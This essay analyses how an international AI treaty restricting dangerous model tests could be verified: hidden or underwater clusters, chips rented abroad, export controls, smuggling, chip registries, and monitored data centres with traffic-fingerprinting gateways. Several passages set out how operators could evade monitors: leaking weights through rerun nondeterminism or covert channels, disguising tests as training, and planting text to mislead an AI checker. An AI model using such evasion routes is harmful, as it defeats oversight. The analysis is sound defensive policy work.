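A state might try to hide a large cluster underwater. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reviewed the underwater data centres that companies have built or announced, and asked whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They then estimated whether heat, sound or satellite images would reveal the site. Their figures are order-of-magnitude calculations, not measurements, because no underwater data centre of that size exists.

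The cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Each pod would have to handle 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater installation. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW. Power and cooling are still manageable, because submarine cables already carry much larger loads and seawater removes the heat.

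Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians on land can unplug a faulty connector and clean it, but a part that fails in a sealed underwater pod stays broken until a ship lifts the pod out. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could get around this with many spare parts and connections, but that doing so would take a lot of money and time.

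Heat is a poor signal because the current in open coastal water would usually dilute it until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. The surface would warm noticeably only in calm water such as a lake, where the estimated rise is 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below.

Sound is a slightly better signal. Electrical transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms also make a similar hum. Inspectors would need the right to place sensors or to send small underwater vehicles to look at the source.

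Satellites cannot see a working pod at these depths, but they can detect its construction. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. A limited number of shipyards can make the pods. Ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect those that stop broadcasting. This monitoring works poorly if the state finished construction before the agreement began or disguised it as ordinary offshore work, although repair ships would probably keep returning to the site.

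Teague and colleagues conclude that secret evaluation would be much harder on the seabed than at an underground site or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. This is less reassuring about sites on land, where they expect technicians, deliveries and building work to attract little notice.

### Why a search for buildings misses tests

The interruptions that make the seabed a poor place to train a model would barely affect a test. At Meta's rate of interruptions per chip, a 35-hour test on 16 H100s would have about a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted. A test this small could also run in an office, so nobody would need to put it under the sea.

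A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of reliable detection, is 625 times as large as the cluster in the example. If better satellites and software lowered that limit tenfold, to 1,000, they would make secret training much easier to detect, but the example cluster would still be more than 60 times too small to detect reliably. A short test could also begin and end between two images of the same place, whereas the largest data centres take months or years to build, which gives satellites many chances to photograph them.

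The contrast is smaller for modest training runs. At the speed assumed earlier for training, 5,000 H100s would take about eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the Scher draft, and the site would draw only about 5 MW. A search for buildings therefore works best against developers who want to train a very large model or to train quickly. A patient developer could exceed the stricter limits at a site that satellites might miss.

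To find a secret test, inspectors would do better to look for people who know about it, or for records of the chips or model weights. An employee might report the test, and a chip registry might show that a cluster is missing. An ordinary-looking building makes neither method harder, though a small test involves fewer people and leaves less paperwork.

### Whether the training run would reveal the model

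A defender of satellite monitoring could reply that a secret test needs a model worth testing, and that the best models are trained at enormous sites. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 MW, so it can't be mistaken for another kind of large building, such as a hospital. If inspectors know every site on that scale, they have a short list of developers who might own a new frontier model, and they can question those developers instead of searching offices.

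This is a good argument for requiring developers to submit new models, because a regulator who sees a large training run can ask for the resulting model. Seeing the run helps less in enforcing a ban on particular tests, because it shows only that a model probably exists. The developer can still copy the finished weights to 16 chips in another building and test them there.

The argument fails altogether for models that developers trained before the agreement, because satellites can no longer detect training runs that are over. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceeded the Scher draft's limit and are already free to download. A party could run a forbidden test on gpt-oss-120B without a training site. The model has roughly 120 billion weights and stores most of them in about 4 bits each, so it takes up some 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100.

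Stolen models and models that developers release openly after the agreement raise the same problem. The 1-terabyte model in the example would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Scher describes AI systems as "trivially copyable" and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough for consumer hardware. His concern is automated research, but copying also makes secret tests easier. Inspectors who know where a model was trained might not know which country a stolen copy had reached.

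Training will also become harder to detect. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10,000 H100s four months to train today would need only about 1,100 for four months if trained two years from now. The cooling equipment would shrink from towers to something like a hotel's chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that newer training methods can spread the work over several small sites or run on consumer chips, which makes any limit based on facility size harder to enforce.

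The newest models may continue to need huge data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a dangerous test does not require the newest model. A model good enough to help design a pathogen remains good enough after better ones appear, and each year a smaller cluster can train an equally capable model.

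## Following chips and rented computing across borders

A developer can run a test offshore without shipping any chips. It can rent chips abroad and upload the model's weights or send them on a drive. Customs officers would therefore not detect the test even if they searched every server leaving the country.

Suppose a developer rents 16 H100s, normally two servers with eight chips each, for two days in a state that has not joined the agreement. At the speeds assumed earlier, they would finish a billion-token test in 17.5 to 35 hours, which leaves time to upload a one-terabyte model first. The rental comes to 768 chip-hours, or about $2,300 if an H100 costs $3 an hour. The data centre may have bought and reported its chips legally.

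No agreement has had to deal with such a rental yet, so the best evidence on cross-border evasion comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China never accepted these controls and has no duty to help enforce them, so evasion might be less common under an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. But a ban on tests could fail with less evasion, whereas the export controls can slow the training of large models even if a few hundred chips get through.

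### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the world's top ten importers of AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had given them reason to think so by advising that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this earlier advice.

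The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted chips into China. On 24 November the United States put the company and six related entities on its trade blacklist, The Straits Times reported in *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

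Such rentals are a large part of China's computing supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that they would provide about 24 per cent of it by the end of 2026, with three quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the institute's figures as roughly 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million. The total is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. On the institute's figures, a rental of 16 chips would be 1/62,500 of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

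### The rule of 16 November

The US Bureau of Industry and Security acted against these rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule released on 16 November that took effect three days later. Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced American chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or through someone else. The data centre can be in any country. The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

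A separate licence requirement, based on destination alone, covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals among preapproved entities.

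The rule can apply even if the chips don't move. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them on a large scale to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

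The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100's TPP is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. TechCrunch arrived at the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 16 rented chips total 256,000 TPP, about 2 per cent of the threshold. If an American developer rented the same chips, they would not count towards the threshold.

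The rule also made it easier to send a model abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The government never enforced the wider rule containing this requirement and has now formally repealed it. The United States therefore has a new control on renting out chips, but has dropped the requirement that would have applied when a developer uploaded its model's weights abroad.

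It is unclear whether the bureau had the legal authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The bureau now maintains that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

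Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The foreign ministry called the new US rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. A host state outside an AI agreement could make the same complaint if the members tried to police its data centres.

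It is too early to tell whether the rule on remote access works. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times, but the rule had been in force for only one day, and existing providers had until about mid-February to obtain licences. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of its data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

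### What the smuggling estimates rest on

Smuggling is a separate problem from renting because the chips themselves end up in China. The central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the interval is so wide.

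A newer estimate from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models where chips go after production, is higher. The firm believes that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, assuming that the figure counts only the power of the chips themselves. If it counts the power of whole data centres, at 1 to 1.4 kW per H100, it would correspond to about 1.1 to 1.5 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's interval. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, so the two estimates may disagree less than they seem to.

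Trade records provide a partial check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices may classify the same goods differently. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

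Criminal cases give some idea of how inspections fail. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, $510 million of which allegedly went on to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the defendants allegedly deceived auditors with substitute servers and transferred identification labels. In Taiwan, authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Japan as the declared destination. Seventy-four of the servers reached China. At eight chips per server, those 74 hold 592 chips, enough for 37 clusters of 16.

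### Tracking each chip from the factory

Inspectors could use a chip registry to make it harder to build a hidden cluster in a non-party state with chips that a member made or owned. The manufacturer would enter each chip's identity when it leaves the factory, and every owner would then report any sale, move or scrapping. Inspectors would visit sites and compare the chips they found with the entries.

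The alleged use of transferred labels suggests that inspectors should not rely on stickers or serial numbers printed on the case. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to fake, because inspectors could have the chip sign a random number and check the signature against the registry.

Sampling also works poorly when only a few servers are missing. Suppose a site has 10,000 registered chips in 1,250 servers, and someone has moved two of the servers abroad. If inspectors check 125 servers at random, their chance of discovering that at least one is missing is 1 − (1125/1250 × 1124/1249), or about 19 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need to check roughly 68 per cent of the servers. Checking every chip electronically would avoid this problem, but only if the software could not be fooled and the owners agreed to run it.

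No international registry exists, but parts of one do, such as the monthly reports that suppliers must send the bureau about exempt shipments to American companies in the five countries. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, and expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post reports that the requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, so Malaysia's records would omit a cluster of Chinese chips.

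Owners would pay for reporting and inspections, and might not want rivals to learn where their chips are. A registry would be worth this cost for controlling large clusters, but it would not reveal the rental, because the 16 chips would stay in their registered building throughout.

### Checking location by signal delay

Between inspections, a registry depends on owners to report honestly when they move a chip. Location checks would let inspectors test those reports remotely. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took.

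No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal's round trip to a chip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so a more realistic limit is 100 × *t* km.

Suppose the registry places a chip in Johor Bahru, about 25 km from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's answer reaches the landmark 2 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip is within 300 km, and probably within 200. It can't be in Beijing, roughly 4,500 km away, because the round trip would take 30 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and at least 45 through fibre.

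The check can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A chip that takes 50 milliseconds to answer might be in Beijing, or it might be in Johor Bahru on a congested network. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up every slow or missing answer, including those from honest owners with poor connections.

Locating a chip is also harder near borders. A circle of 300 km around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so if only one of the three countries had joined an agreement, verifying it would need a more precise method. Additional landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all their circles. But 25 km of fibre adds only a quarter of a millisecond to a round trip, and ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide the difference between Singapore and Johor Bahru.

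Without the secret key, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. If someone extracted the key, the check would fail without warning. Members would also have to pay for landmarks and security updates. Owners might fear that a feature that reports a chip's location could one day be used to switch the chip off.

Wasil and colleagues' 2024 survey lists chip location tracking among the methods that depend on hardware. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks for exported chips, and Nvidia said that December that it had built optional software to do this. The November rule relies on licences and customer checks instead. A location check would help find smuggled chips, but it would correctly show the 16 rented ones in the data centre where they had always been.

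### Limiting supply to states outside the agreement

Members could also refuse or limit chip sales to states that have not joined. This would slow the construction of new clusters in a host state, including those for a developer's foreign subsidiary. The November rule is a unilateral version of this design, since the bureau can refuse licences for the five countries and designate more. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

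The January 2025 rule had set limits for each country. It also let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for more than a hundred clusters of 16. Small exemptions like this spare universities and ordinary companies a lot of paperwork and do little harm if the aim is to control training.

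American limits on chip supply work because buyers have few other sources of comparable chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews. But China would also have to join the limits, because otherwise a host state cut off from American chips would have a reason to buy Chinese ones.

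The costs would fall on chip makers and on countries that want to host data centres. In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A country in that position might join an agreement to keep its supply of chips, which may be the best argument for supply limits. But supply limits don't affect the chips a country already has, and the rental needs only two existing servers.

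### Asking cloud customers who they are

A customer check is the first of these designs that could produce a record of the rental. The cloud provider asks each customer for its name, owners and ultimate parent, verifies the answers and keeps them. If the customer resells computing or trains models for others, the provider asks about those clients too. The record helps with both rented chips and foreign subsidiaries because it can link a customer in the host state to a developer at home.

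The November rule extends such checks to countries where American inspectors have no right of entry. Suppliers have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a reason to cooperate even if its government does not. Members of an AI agreement could attach the same condition to their chip sales in states outside it.

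Some data centres would struggle to comply. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Jakarta Post, says that many have promised their customers confidentiality, and that some provide only the building and its equipment while a tenant decides who uses the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

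In the example, a provider that checked every customer would know that the developer had rented 16 chips on particular dates. The inspectors could then ask the developer what it had run. Under the broader clause discussed earlier, the developer would be accountable for a test abroad. But the rental record would not prove that it had run a test, because developers also rent chips for ordinary work. The customer on record might also be a company with no visible connection to the developer. Customer checks are probably better at deterring companies than at catching governments, which can more easily set up such a company and invent a business for it.

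The American checks screen for customers connected to China and other embargoed countries, so they would not produce even this record for most developers. An AI agreement would also need checks on developers from its own member states.

### Reporting large rentals

Providers could instead send inspectors a report whenever a customer rents more than a certain amount of computing. The closest requirement in force is the November rule's, which requires a licence at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A reporting threshold of that size would be useful against a foreign training run, since that many chips could reach the Scher draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about two weeks at the training speed assumed earlier. The rental in the example is 47 times too small to trigger a report.

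A two-day run on 16 H100s would also fall below a threshold based on total computing. Even at their theoretical peak, the chips would perform only about 5.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, and the Scher draft's monitoring threshold is 10^22.

Inspectors could lower the threshold to 16 chips, or 256,000 TPP. A provider with 100,000 H100s that rented out a tenth of them in blocks of 16 for two days at a time would have 625 rentals running at once and file about 114,000 reports a year. Very few of these rentals would involve anything relevant to an agreement. A developer could also rent fewer chips for longer, or divide the work among providers, so inspectors would have to add up each customer's rentals across companies that normally compete.

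These reports would reveal a lot about honest customers. A sudden increase in a start-up's rentals might show that it was about to release a product, and a similar increase at a drug company might show that a research project was going well. If the inspectors came from a rival state, companies would worry about industrial espionage. Tan argues for a secure, confidential reporting system, which would help, but somebody would still hold a valuable database.

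The November rule, which has a threshold of 750 H100s, has already had commercial costs. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that banks and funds have slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody has reported a cancelled deal. A much lower threshold would extend the legal uncertainty to smaller providers, which have fewer lawyers.

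A more workable rule would require providers to check customers and keep records of rentals of any size, but to report only the large ones automatically. Inspectors could then ask about a named developer over a limited period. They would see far less about everyone else, and providers would not have to write routine reports on smaller rentals. But inspectors would have to suspect the developer first. They would also depend on the provider to answer honestly, and in a non-party state the only penalty for refusing might be the loss of future chips. Even if the provider did answer, its billing records would show 16 chips, two days and a customer's name, and inspectors would need records of the work itself to learn whether the customer had tested a model.

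## Monitored facilities and the records they keep

A monitored facility would produce a record of computing that a cloud provider's bills leave out. Inspectors would know how many chips a declared data centre holds and where every cable out of the building goes. They would also have enough evidence about the traffic on those cables to check the operator's claims later about what the chips were doing. Nobody appears to have built such a facility, but researchers have published several designs since 2025, and some of the parts are on sale.

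### National and joint sites

Most monitored facilities would be ordinary national data centres. A company would still own the building and serve its customers there, while inspectors from another country would install devices on the cables and return periodically to check them.

Harack and colleagues, in a plan led from Oxford University, propose that rival states jointly build, maintain and guard a "neutral mutually verified data center" as part of the inspection system. It would run sensitive computations on data that neither side can read. If inspectors wanted to check past activity in a national data centre, its operator would send the relevant data to the joint centre in encrypted form. A program that both sides had reviewed would examine the data and report only the result. The plan therefore needs simple verification hardware in the national data centres and a joint centre to check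 what that hardware records.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya instead puts the checking machines inside the operator's building, so that confidential data never leaves it, even encrypted. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the Scher draft, and presents the system as a working draft for others to criticise. Baker and colleagues would accept either location. In their version, the inspectors' side supplies and runs the checking machines, while the operator guards the room and controls what leaves it.

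### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors would do most of their on-site work at the start, comparing the building with its plans, identifying the hardware and tracing the connections. Nuclear inspectors already check buildings this way for hidden rooms or pipes. Harack and colleagues expect cameras and other sensors to take over afterwards, with inspectors returning for random checks or when the operator wants to change the equipment. The sensors would detect somebody opening a cabinet but not what the chips inside were computing, so the operator could accept many of them without revealing secrets.

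Frequent hardware failures make it hard to keep racks sealed. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. To fix some of these, a technician would have to open a sealed rack and could swap a part while it was open. Harack and colleagues point out that losing contact with a chip is poor evidence of tampering, because chips often fail for innocent reasons. Inspectors would need several kinds of evidence about the same rack, such as its power use and network traffic, to tell a repair from a violation.

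### Fingerprinting the traffic

Once inspectors know which chips are in the building, they need to know what data goes in and out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway device, and all traffic between the chips and the outside world has to pass through one or more of them. The gateway usually sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming requests, so it handles requests and answers in readable form.

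The gateway calculates a hash for each group of network packets. A hash is a short number computed from the data, 256 bits long in the paper's estimates. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. The gateway sends the inspectors only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Months later, the inspectors can pick a hash and ask for the data behind it. The operator can't substitute more innocent data because its hash would not match.

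The hashes show inspectors roughly how much traffic passed and when, and they could also reveal very short messages. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 tokens. If the gateway hashed each token separately and the packets contained nothing else unpredictable, inspectors could calculate all 200,000 hashes beforehand and look up each one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip, running at the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, could try 5.2 × 10^20 combinations in a month, enough to recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. Sending ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

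The operator also needs to know that the inspectors' device sends out only hashes. The fibre that carries them passes through a splitter, a piece of fused glass that copies the light into a second fibre, so the operator receives everything the inspectors receive and can recalculate every hash. A splitter contains no circuits or software, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

An operator might hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as connection numbers that a sender can choose freely. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also briefly delays packets so that they leave on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

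The records are cheap to store. Cankaya and colleagues assume a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The inspectors would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and ordinary compression or larger groups of packets would reduce them a great deal.

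### Declaring the work and rerunning a sample

A hash is of little use until the operator explains what it stands for. In Cankaya's system, the operator keeps a list, called a manifest, that links each series of hashes to a piece of work, such as a customer's request and the model's answer. Inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator supplies the traffic behind them. The checking machines first confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the declared model on the declared input to check whether it produces the same answer.

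Rerunning a model on the same input may not give exactly the same answer, even if the operator is honest. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which occasionally changes a word in the model's output. Cankaya therefore wants the operator to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, so this adds little record-keeping.

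If inspectors tolerated small differences, the operator could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, based on an earlier study of rerun answers. At a site with 200,000 chips, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is answering requests and the operator controls every answer, but they still consider these differences by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

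In Cankaya's system, neither side has to trust the other's computers. At least three small clusters perform each check: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Their results must agree before anything leaves the room. Each cluster can use fast AI chips that its owner doesn't fully trust, as long as a much simpler computer supervises them. The simple computer gives the AI chips the declared input but not the declared answer, so a compromised chip cannot repeat the answer it is supposed to check.

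The number of checks depends on how small a violation the inspectors want to find. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 checks, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand. A very large data centre doesn't need more checks than a small one to detect the same share of false records.

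Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. An operator who can't produce the data behind a hash has failed the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the three clusters produce different results, they release nothing and the mismatch leads to an investigation. Cankaya leaves negotiators to decide how to investigate, which is a serious gap, since an operator who can blame every mismatch on faulty hardware has little to fear. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then demand closer access to the chips concerned, and only later call for a pause or a partial penalty.

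### Would this catch a small test?

The billion-token test from earlier takes 16 H100s about 17.5 hours, or 280 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s can supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the test would use about 0.012 per cent of one day's capacity.

Suppose the developer runs the test on the site's chips but records it as ordinary customer traffic. If each record represents a similar amount of computing, 3,000 random checks of that day's records have about a 30 per cent chance of including part of the test. The chance falls to about 1 per cent if the inspectors spread the 3,000 checks over a month's records. They would need about 26,000 checks of that day's records for a 95 per cent chance.

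If each check covers one answer of 10,000 tokens, 26,000 checks take only about a quarter of the computing used by the test itself. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If the inspectors had to imitate the operator's chips in software, the checks could take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. The 26,000 checks would then take roughly 700,000 chip-hours.

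Even if the sample includes the test, a rerun may not expose it. The developer may have recorded the model, questions and answers truthfully and lied only about their purpose, in which case the rerun would match the record. Cankaya considers this the hardest kind of violation to detect, since an approved model is doing something forbidden. The checking machines would have to read the text and recognise a power-grid test, probably with the help of another AI model. That model could make mistakes, and the text might contain instructions meant to mislead it.

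A developer might instead try to keep the test out of the traffic records and send only the result out of the building. The gateway offers much weaker protection against this. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit hidden signals, such as radio or interference on power lines, to rates below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the pass or fail results of a 500-question test would take half a second, and four pages of attack instructions produced by a forbidden test would take less than two minutes.

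Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent hidden work inside the facility, and that very small leaks are probably impossible to stop. The gateway fingerprints incoming traffic, so an operator would have to disguise the test questions, but the design does not limit what an operator can hide in incoming data. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. A test that uses 0.012 per cent of a day's computing would probably fall within the measurement error. Devices on the network between the chips would have a better chance of finding it, but they have to handle far more data.

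### Telling an evaluation from training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts with a program, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An evaluation also gives a model tasks and scores its attempts, but it doesn't adjust the weights. Both spend most of their time generating and scoring answers, so they can look very similar on a power meter.

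Baker and colleagues think power measurements might distinguish AI development from deployment, but say the measurements are too coarse to enforce rules on specific kinds of either. Cankaya describes an AI inspector built by Hausenloy and Li that used readings such as power, memory and temperature to distinguish training from ordinary model use. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes the two.

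A developer could exploit the resemblance between reinforcement learning and evaluation to hide a violation. If an agreement limits further training of finished models, the developer might declare reinforcement learning as an evaluation. If the agreement forbids a certain test but allows training, the developer might declare the test as a training run.

Tracking the weights removes much of this ambiguity. The operator records a hash of the weights when a job starts and another when it ends. If the two match, the job did not change that model. If they differ, the job included some training, and inspectors can rerun a few steps from saved copies to see whether the declared training explains the change. One of Cankaya's sample rules would require developers to commit to hashes of every saved version of a model and of the training data used between versions. The hashes would have to cover every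 file the model loads, because developers can store the effects of training in a small add-on file and leave the main weights untouched.

This method assumes that the chips actually used the recorded weights. Proving the model's identity is a separate problem. The method also needs more equipment than fingerprinting a chatbot's answers. Cankaya notes that a group of a few hundred chips can answer requests without sending its internal traffic past a gateway. To monitor training, inspectors need either a much larger sealed area or devices that can sample the very fast connections that link chips to each other and to storage.

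Unchanged weights don't prove that nobody will train on the results, since the developer can save the answers and use them later. A genuine training run on power-grid attacks also reveals how good the model is at them, because training involves scoring its attempts. An agreement that forbids evaluating a model on such tasks should therefore also cover training on them, or developers could legally get the information the ban was meant to deny them.

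### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would not rely on gateways alone, and describe six layers that could each, in principle, verify an agreement on its own. They focus mainly on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but also consider whether each layer might help verify smaller uses of a powerful model.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Prospects against small-scale use |
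|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | signed records of what the chips ran | might work |
| Network taps | copies or samples of data passing between chips | might work |
| Analogue sensors | power use and other physical signs of undeclared work | poor, because of measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from employees | poor, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | poor, for the same reason |
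| National intelligence | information from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | poor, for the same reason |

The layers are therefore much less redundant for a secret test than for a secret training run. Only two of the six independent ways to detect a large violation remain for a secret test, and those two need the most new technology. The security features already built into chips are convenient, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid that expense because inspectors can add them to existing chips, but the taps that capture the most information would require changes to the hardware right beside the chips.

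The personnel layers can still help indirectly, because an operator who wants to defeat the taps may need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could reveal the attempt. The personnel layers are also the only ones that states could set up at short notice.

### What has been built

Several components are in everyday use for other purposes. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt that copy and timestamp trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic. Nobody has yet built a device that does this in fixed circuits without software, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

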